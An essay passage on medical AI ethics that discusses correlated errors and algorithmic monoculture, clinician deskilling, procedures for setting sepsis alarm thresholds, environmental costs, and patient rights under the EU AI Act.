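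Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Only six studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting AI errors, and only two found that they did. In another, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86 per cent of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. The two studies in which explanations helped used designs meant to make doctors think again, and one of these designs presented arguments for competing diagnoses.

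Hospitals should therefore test an explanation like any other part of a clinical tool, and leave it out if it makes decisions worse. The findings support London's view that evidence of results should come first. They do not count against every use of explanations, because the studies did not test whether explanations help investigators find faults or patients challenge decisions.

### What a review of 227 articles can show

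Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, tested whether the four principles cover the concerns people raise about medical AI. They screened 10,107 abstracts, selected 227 articles, and sorted the ethical issues in them into 29 categories, all of which fitted under the four principles. They placed transparency, which 93 articles discussed, under respect for autonomy, and accountability, which 45 discussed, under justice.

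The result shows that the four headings are broad, but the study's method made that result likely. Gorelik and colleagues used the four principles as their main codes and looked for more specific issues within them. They also included only articles that treated AI as working with human input or oversight. This excluded systems that act alone, for which the case for explicability is strongest.

Floridi and colleagues had done a similar exercise seven years earlier and found that 47 principles fitted under five headings. The later team sorted the concerns into four groups, so we cannot determine how many principles there should be by sorting them. Transparency could equally go under non-maleficence, since it helps people find errors, and moving it there would not change what a hospital has to do.

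Classifying a concern under a principle also does not tell anyone how to act on it. Suppose a hospital can buy an interpretable model that catches 80 of every 100 cancers or an opaque one that catches 88, with the same number of false alarms. Placing transparency under autonomy does not help the hospital choose, and neither does making it a fifth principle. Gorelik and colleagues accept that the principles are only a starting point and can conflict.

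The hospital needs a more specific rule. The rule might allow the opaque model if a trial in similar patients has shown a benefit, a radiologist still reads every scan, and a named person investigates missed cancers. The rule should be stricter for a system that decides who gets a scarce treatment. Patients should be able to learn the main reasons for their ranking and correct mistakes in their records, and the hospital should accept some loss of accuracy if only a simpler model lets them do so.

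## Proposals for systems that affect many patients at once

Explicability is one proposed addition to the four principles. Other proposals start from the number of patients a system affects. A doctor who is worried about one patient can check on her more often, but a hospital that installs an alarm usually sets one threshold for everybody on the ward. A lower threshold helps the patients whose illness it catches but takes nurses' time from the others, so the trade-off is between patients.

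Scale also changes the effect of mistakes. Doctors who work separately often overlook different patients, whereas doctors who rely on the same software may overlook the same ones. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same patients, or the same kinds of patient, because many decisions rest on one system. Several writers want to borrow from public health ethics, which has long dealt with trade-offs between people, for example in vaccination programs.

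### Two readers who miss the same cancers

Suppose two radiologists read every mammogram and each misses 5 per cent of cancers. A cancer goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens for 0.25 per cent of cancers (0.05 × 0.05). If they miss the same cancers, it happens for 5 per cent, and the second reader catches nothing the first missed. Each reader's accuracy is the same in both situations, so testing the readers separately would not reveal the difference.

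Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the share of cancers each reader misses and *φ* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), the chance that both miss a cancer is

*p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between the readers' misses | Cancers both miss, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 120 |
| 0.5 | about 263 |
| 1 | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 multiplies the missed cancers nearly fivefold. But independent readers cause more unnecessary recalls. If each reader also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy women, and the clinic recalls every woman whom either reader flags, it will recall 9.75 per cent of healthy women with independent readers and 5 per cent with identical ones.

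Some medical evidence suggests that AI systems share mistakes. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models that outline structures in medical images, such as polyps, brain tumours and parts of the eye. The models used 11 publicly available base models that other developers had trained on large collections of images. The researchers scored each outline by its overlap with a reference outline. When two models had the same base, or two closely related ones, their scores across images correlated at 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task, compared with 0.23 to 0.68 for other pairs.

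They then counted the lowest third of scores as failures and calculated how many independent models a group was worth. For *M* models whose failures have an average correlation of *ρ*, this number is

*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.5, for example, four models are equivalent to 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent ones. Groups of four models with different bases were equivalent, on average, to between 1.6 and 2.9 independent ones, depending on the task. A hospital that buys four products to check one another may therefore get the equivalent of about two independent products. But the study tested simplified research models, not products in clinical use, so it doesn't show how many patients shared errors harm.

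Models sometimes make the same mistake because a case is hard, not because they share software. Two doctors working independently can both miss a tumour that hardly shows on the scan. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, including how much of their agreement is attributed to hard cases. Choi and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each image, and the gap between pairs of models with the same base and other pairs remained.

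Buying from different companies does not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company made especially similar errors, but that more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Doctors' errors are also correlated. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared prominent AI models for skin conditions with board-certified dermatologists. Within each group, members tended to fail on the same patients, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. But Toups and colleagues found racial disparities in the pattern of the models' failures that did not appear in the doctors'. Replacing doctors with software may not make errors more uniform overall, but it can change which patients they affect.

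### Whether one shared algorithm is worse than many

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person, and both can be worse off when they adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own judgement.

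The same thing can happen in a medical example with invented figures. Two clinics each have one place in a treatment program. Grace would gain two years of life from it, Ben one year and Carl nothing. The clinics choose in turn, and each takes the highest patient left on its ranking. A clinic's own ranking is correct 50 per cent of the time, swaps Grace and Ben 25 per cent of the time, and swaps Ben and Carl 25 per cent of the time. The software's ranking is correct 60 per cent of the time and makes each of these mistakes 20 per cent of the time.

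| | Each clinic ranks for itself | Both use the software |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking puts Grace first | 75% | 80% |
| Carl gets the place Ben should have had | 18.75% | 20% |
| Average years gained by all three patients | 2.81 | 2.80 |

When both clinics use the software, Carl gets a place every time it ranks him above Ben, which is 20 per cent of the time. When they rank separately, he gets one only if the first clinic takes Grace and the second then ranks him above Ben, which happens 18.75 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.25). Yet each clinic does better for its own patient by using the software, whatever the other clinic does, so both will adopt it. The loss is tiny here, and it would disappear if the software made each mistake 18 per cent of the time instead of 20. Still, a tool's accuracy in one clinic is not enough to decide whether every clinic should use it.

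Creel and Hellman (2022) are more concerned with the people an algorithm rejects. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, they write mainly about jobs and loans. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is arbitrary, but they argue that one such decision does not usually wrong an applicant, because employers have no general duty to choose by good criteria. The moral problem arises when a whole sector uses the same algorithm and shuts the same person out everywhere. An algorithm can do this while passing every standard test of fairness between groups.

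The first part of this argument does not apply well to medicine, because a doctor has a duty to act for her patient's good, so a single arbitrary decision can already wrong him. The second part applies easily. If three hospitals use the same software and it misreads a patient's unusual skin condition, he may get the same wrong answer at each and take their agreement as confirmation. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to algorithms so that they don't all give the same result. That might suit allocating scarce places, but a patient who wants a diagnosis would be better served by a second system that makes different mistakes.

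Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one however many algorithms employers use. A shared algorithm shuts out more people only if everyone who scores above a fixed threshold gets a job, and then using several algorithms would create more jobs.

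The number of donor livers is fixed, so ranking every patient by one formula changes who goes without a liver but not how many do. A hospital, however, will treat every case of sepsis it finds, so more patients go untreated if all its safeguards miss the same patients than if they miss different ones. The objection to monoculture is therefore stronger for diagnosis and alarms than for rationing.

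Hedden and Raghavan also note that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than many interacting ones. They suggest combining several algorithms into one that averages their scores. In their simulations with 1,000 job candidates, employers made the best hires when they shared such a combination, did almost as well with separate algorithms, and did worst with one ordinary shared algorithm. But they accept that building one may be too expensive, because somebody would have to collect all the data that the separate developers use.

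The objection they find most persuasive concerns learning. If everyone follows the same advice, nobody discovers whether an option it ranks low is better. Suppose every hospital's software ranks treatment A above treatment B because B did badly in a few early patients. Few patients will then get B, so if the ranking is wrong, doctors may never find out. Randomised trials, which deliberately give some patients B, are a partial remedy, but they need funding.

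### Harms from AI that works well

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to catch a system's mistakes. This works best when the doctor's errors are independent of the system's, but a successful system can make them less independent.

de Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, describes how this pressure arises. If a doctor follows the software and the patient does badly, she shares responsibility with the hospital and the vendor. If she rejects its advice and the patient does badly, her decision may look reckless. Disagreement therefore needs a justification and agreement does not. A doctor who responds sensibly to these incentives will agree more often, including when the software is wrong.

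De Melo-Martín also thinks accurate predictions can become hard to refuse. A healthy woman who learns she has a high risk of a disease becomes a "patient-in-waiting", with more tests and appointments. She may feel irresponsible if she declines them, and her doctor may feel negligent for not ordering them. The tests will sometimes save her life, but a prediction that nobody asked for can limit her freedom even if it is correct and she may legally ignore it. A clinic could reduce the pressure by asking patients beforehand which risks they want to know about, and by telling them when declining further tests is reasonable.

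Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after.

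Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795) before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined without AI.

The doctors may have come to depend on the software to direct their attention, but the study cannot establish this. Nobody assigned patients at random to colonoscopy with or without AI, so the two groups of unaided patients may have differed. The centres were also busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The result is a good reason to investigate further but not yet proof that AI makes doctors worse.

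If the effect is real, it is more serious when it reaches many doctors at once. One doctor who loses her skill can ask a colleague for help, but if every doctor in a region has relied on the same product for years, patients have no good substitute when it fails or goes offline. Patients who refuse AI would also get worse care than they would have had before it was introduced. Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations unaided and track how many growths they find, but those patients would give up whatever benefit the software offers. Practising on recorded examinations might preserve some of the skill without withholding the software from patients.

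### Why consent cannot choose a threshold

Doctors usually settle a difficult trade-off by asking the patient. In *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, Nyrup (2021) argues that this works only when the trade-off is among one patient's own values. A patient can decide whether a longer life is worth the side effects of chemotherapy, because he will get both. Consent cannot settle a trade-off in which one person benefits and another bears the burden.

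Nyrup thinks many AI systems resemble public health measures, even when hospitals use them at the bedside, because they affect a population of patients and an institution decides whether to install them. The same was true of the contact-tracing apps that governments introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some governments wanted to collect the data centrally for research, and security experts objected to the risk to privacy. Individual consent could not resolve this dispute, because the apps worked only if enough people joined. Refusing to share data does not fully protect a person either, if a model trained on other people's data can infer private facts about her.

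The argument applies to a sepsis alarm, for example. In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and nurses spend ten minutes checking each patient the alarm flags.

| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Nurses' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 5 | 300 | 57.5 hours |
| Medium | 35 | 15 | 120 | about 26 hours |
| High | 25 | 25 | 40 | about 11 hours |

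Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches ten more cases, each of which requires about an hour and a half of nurses' time. Moving from medium to low catches another ten, but each requires more than three hours. A patient with a weak immune system may want the low threshold, while a man recovering from a hip operation, who needs a nurse's help to reach the toilet, may prefer the high one. Neither can consent on behalf of the other, and if every patient had a veto, the hospital could never set a threshold.

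A majority vote would also be a poor solution, because most patients have healthy immune systems and could outvote the few who most need a sensitive alarm. Nyrup gives the example of gay activists in the United States who opposed reporting HIV infections by name in the 1980s, because they had more reason than most people to fear discrimination if the information leaked. He thinks a fair decision must take such reasons into account, though they need not always prevail.

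### Four conditions for a legitimate decision

Nyrup recommends accountability for reasonableness, an approach Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for decisions about rationing health care. It sets out how an institution should decide, so that people who disagree with the result still have reason to accept it. It does not rank values or identify the correct threshold. The approach relies on a distinction between a right decision and a legitimate one. Someone may think a jury was wrong to acquit a defendant but accept the verdict because the trial was fair.

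Daniels and Sabin set four conditions. For the sepsis alarm, they might work as follows.

1. **Publicity.** The institution must make its reasons public. The hospital would publish the threshold, the figures in the table and an explanation of why it chose that row.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people, who want terms they can all justify to each other, would accept as relevant. Missed cases, unnecessary antibiotics and lost nursing time all qualify. The fact that the manufacturer supplied the software with a certain setting does not.
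3. **Revision and appeals.** People must be able to challenge the decision, and the institution must be able to change it in light of new evidence or arguments. A nurse who finds that alerts are delaying other care could ask for a review, as could the family of a patient whose sepsis the alarm missed.
4. **Enforcement.** Someone must make sure that the institution meets the other three conditions. This could be a regulator, or a hospital board with the power to suspend the alarm.

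A committee of nurses, doctors and patients might choose the medium threshold, because catching the last ten cases takes twice as much nursing time as catching the previous ten. It might also set a lower threshold for patients with weak immune systems, if a trial shows that the alarm catches too few of their cases. Members should look for a compromise they can all accept, but they can vote if they still disagree.

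Nyrup would keep the four principles, which he thinks are useful for identifying the values at stake, such as the benefit to patients whose sepsis the alarm catches and the harm to patients who lose a nurse's attention. The procedure is for deciding between these values when people cannot agree on how much each one matters.

Its weakness is that a committee could meet all four conditions and still choose badly. The relevance condition would rule out few thresholds, because a hospital could give relevant reasons for any row of the table. Nyrup accepts that a procedure loses legitimacy if it keeps producing terrible results, but it is better for patients if the problem is found sooner. The hospital should therefore compare the alarm's actual results with the figures used to justify it.

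A committee with fair rules can also be unequal in practice. For example, a patient on the committee may not feel able to argue with the hospital's chief doctor. To address this, later writers have proposed two further conditions, that everyone affected should contribute and that institutions should actively reduce differences in knowledge and power. Nyrup suggests another condition, which would encourage committees to ask whether the technology addresses the right problem. On a short-staffed ward, they might conclude that the money for an alarm would be better spent on another nurse.

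This procedure takes time, and a large hospital may use dozens of AI tools, so it would make sense to reserve a full committee for settings that move a serious benefit or burden from some patients to others. Nyrup leaves the practical details to future research. Institutions have used the procedure for rationing, but that experience does not show how well it would work for choosing an alarm threshold.

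### Whether justice already covers populations

One objection is that these proposals require nothing beyond the four principles. Justice already applies to whole groups, as it did in the Belmont Report. A hospital could specify justice as a rule that it must publish its threshold, give relevant reasons and hear appeals. Accountability for reasonableness would then be a way to apply a principle that hospitals already accept.

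Nyrup replies that discussions of justice in medical ethics are mostly about which care a society should provide and who should get it. Public health raises other political questions. When may an institution impose a risk on people who will benefit little themselves, as with compulsory vaccination? May an anti-smoking campaign work by stigmatising smokers if many of them are already disadvantaged? When may an institution impose any measure on people who reject the values behind it?

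The American ethicist Nancy Kass expressed such concerns as six questions for public health programs in *An Ethics Framework for Public Health* (2001). Comparing her questions with the tools of principlism helps to test the objection.

| Kass's question | Nearest equivalent in principlism |
|---|---|
| What are the program's goals? | Beneficence |
| How well does it achieve them? | Beneficence |
| What burdens does it impose? | Non-maleficence and respect for autonomy |
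| Can it reduce the burdens, or is there a better approach? | The conditions for overriding a norm |
| Does it operate fairly? | Justice |
| How can its benefits and burdens be balanced fairly? | Balancing, though without saying who should do it |

Almost everything in her list has an equivalent, so her questions do not show that a principle is missing. They are still useful for a hospital that is considering an alarm because they start with the alarm's purpose, which hospitals that adopted the first Epic model might have examined more carefully.

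Weidener and Fischer (2024), in *Proposing a Principle-Based Approach for Teaching AI Ethics in Medical Education*, would add three principles from public health for medical students to learn:

- **Efficiency** means using resources to produce as much health as possible for the population.
- **Common good orientation** means considering the health of the whole community as well as the individual patient.
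- **Proportionality** means keeping a measure in proportion to the risk it is meant to reduce.

Weidener and Fischer acknowledge that people agree less about the added principles than about the original four. Efficiency and proportionality also add little to beneficence. Common good orientation adds more, but it must be applied carefully. Weidener and Fischer worry that public reluctance to accept AI because of errors and bias could itself conflict with the common good. But treating distrust as an obstacle is a mistake when people have good reasons for it, as the activists in Nyrup's example did.

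The objection is therefore mostly right about what institutions owe to populations. A well-specified principle of justice can cover fair thresholds, and non-maleficence can cover correlated errors, provided hospitals test their systems together as well as individually. The objection is less convincing about who has the authority to decide. The four principles can require a hospital to distribute the burden of false alarms fairly, but people who disagree about what is fair also need to know whose decision they should accept. A procedure for deciding helps with that, whether or not it counts as part of justice.

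### Harms outside the hospital

Even a fair hospital committee would probably consider only the hospital's own patients. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare and medicine*, Vandemeulebroucke (2024) thinks this is too narrow. He calls the usual application of the four principles "local isolationist" because it examines a finished system in one place and ignores what was needed to build and run that system. He proposes five levels of analysis.

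| Level | A question it raises about medical AI |
|---|---|
| Individual and relational | Does the system respect patients' privacy and autonomy? |
| Organisational | Do staff rely on it too much or too little? |
| Societal | Does it repeat biases in its training data? |
| Global | Who bears the environmental costs of building and running it? |
| Historical | What kind of medicine and what environment will it leave to future generations? |

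The global level includes the electricity and water that data centres use, the mining of metals for chips, and electronic waste. The world produced 53.6 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2019, and formal systems handled only 17.4 per cent of it. Much of the rest goes to people, many of them women and children, who burn it or soak it in chemicals to recover the metals. Vandemeulebroucke argues that these burdens fall most heavily on the communities least likely to benefit from medical AI. Some of these communities lack a reliable electricity supply.

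These figures cover all electronics, and medical AI probably accounts for a small part of them. Electricity use also varies greatly between systems, from almost none for a formula with a few dozen weights, like the one for livers, to a good deal for a large language model that answers millions of patients. A hospital needs figures for the product it is considering, and manufacturers could provide them.

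The four principles can accommodate these concerns. Non-maleficence forbids harming anyone, including a child who breaks up old circuit boards in another country. People who use the principles overlook such harms because they usually begin with a patient and a doctor. Vandemeulebroucke's levels are a useful reminder to look further, but they don't provide a way to weigh a cancer detected in Sweden against polluted water near a mine. A hospital can at least choose the less wasteful of two systems that work equally well. Larger trade-offs are a matter for governments, which can regulate mining and waste for every industry.

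### What an individual patient can still claim

Some critics have the opposite worry, that rules for whole systems neglect the individual. Thomas Ploug, a Danish professor of data and AI ethics, and four co-authors argued this in a 2025 commentary, which the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* summarises. They criticise regulation that sorts systems by risk and then sets conditions for developers and hospitals. They say it ignores differences between patients' preferences, overlooks long-term effects and gives patients no part in the process. Patients may reasonably disagree about how much inaccuracy or bias they will accept, even in a system that regulators consider safe.

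The main example in these proposals is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which classes much medical AI as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, and the organisations that use them must monitor how they perform. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

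*Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* supports part of the criticism. It notes that the Act mainly imposes obligations and creates few new rights, although people can complain about violations. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes a stronger view, that the Act establishes no duties to the patients a system affects. That view is slightly overstated, because the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. But this right covers only the uses the Act lists, so it usually excludes patients whose scans are analysed by a medical device.

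Ploug and his co-authors propose four rights for patients when AI contributes to diagnosis or treatment planning. Patients could ask for an explanation, give or withdraw consent, get a second opinion, and refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data used without their consent. The last right would apply if a health service scanned people's social media posts for signs of depression.

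These rights can coexist with a shared threshold. Giving one patient an explanation takes nothing important from others, and a patient who asks staff to switch off her sepsis alarm saves them time. But a patient with the right to choose her own threshold could set it very low and use up nursing time that others need. Hospitals can therefore freely grant rights that place little burden on other patients, and use a fair procedure to set limits when the burden is heavy.

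Formal rights may also achieve little. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that people can receive a disclosure without understanding it. The paper recommends testing whether safeguards work in practice and making them stronger for systems that have more authority or could do more serious or lasting harm.

Ploug and Holm (2023) argue in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* that a second opinion need not come from a doctor. If it comes from another AI system, its value depends on how often the two systems make the same errors. For the right to a second opinion to be useful, hospitals would need to know which systems fail on the same patients. Regulators could require developers to release case-by-case results so that others can check this.
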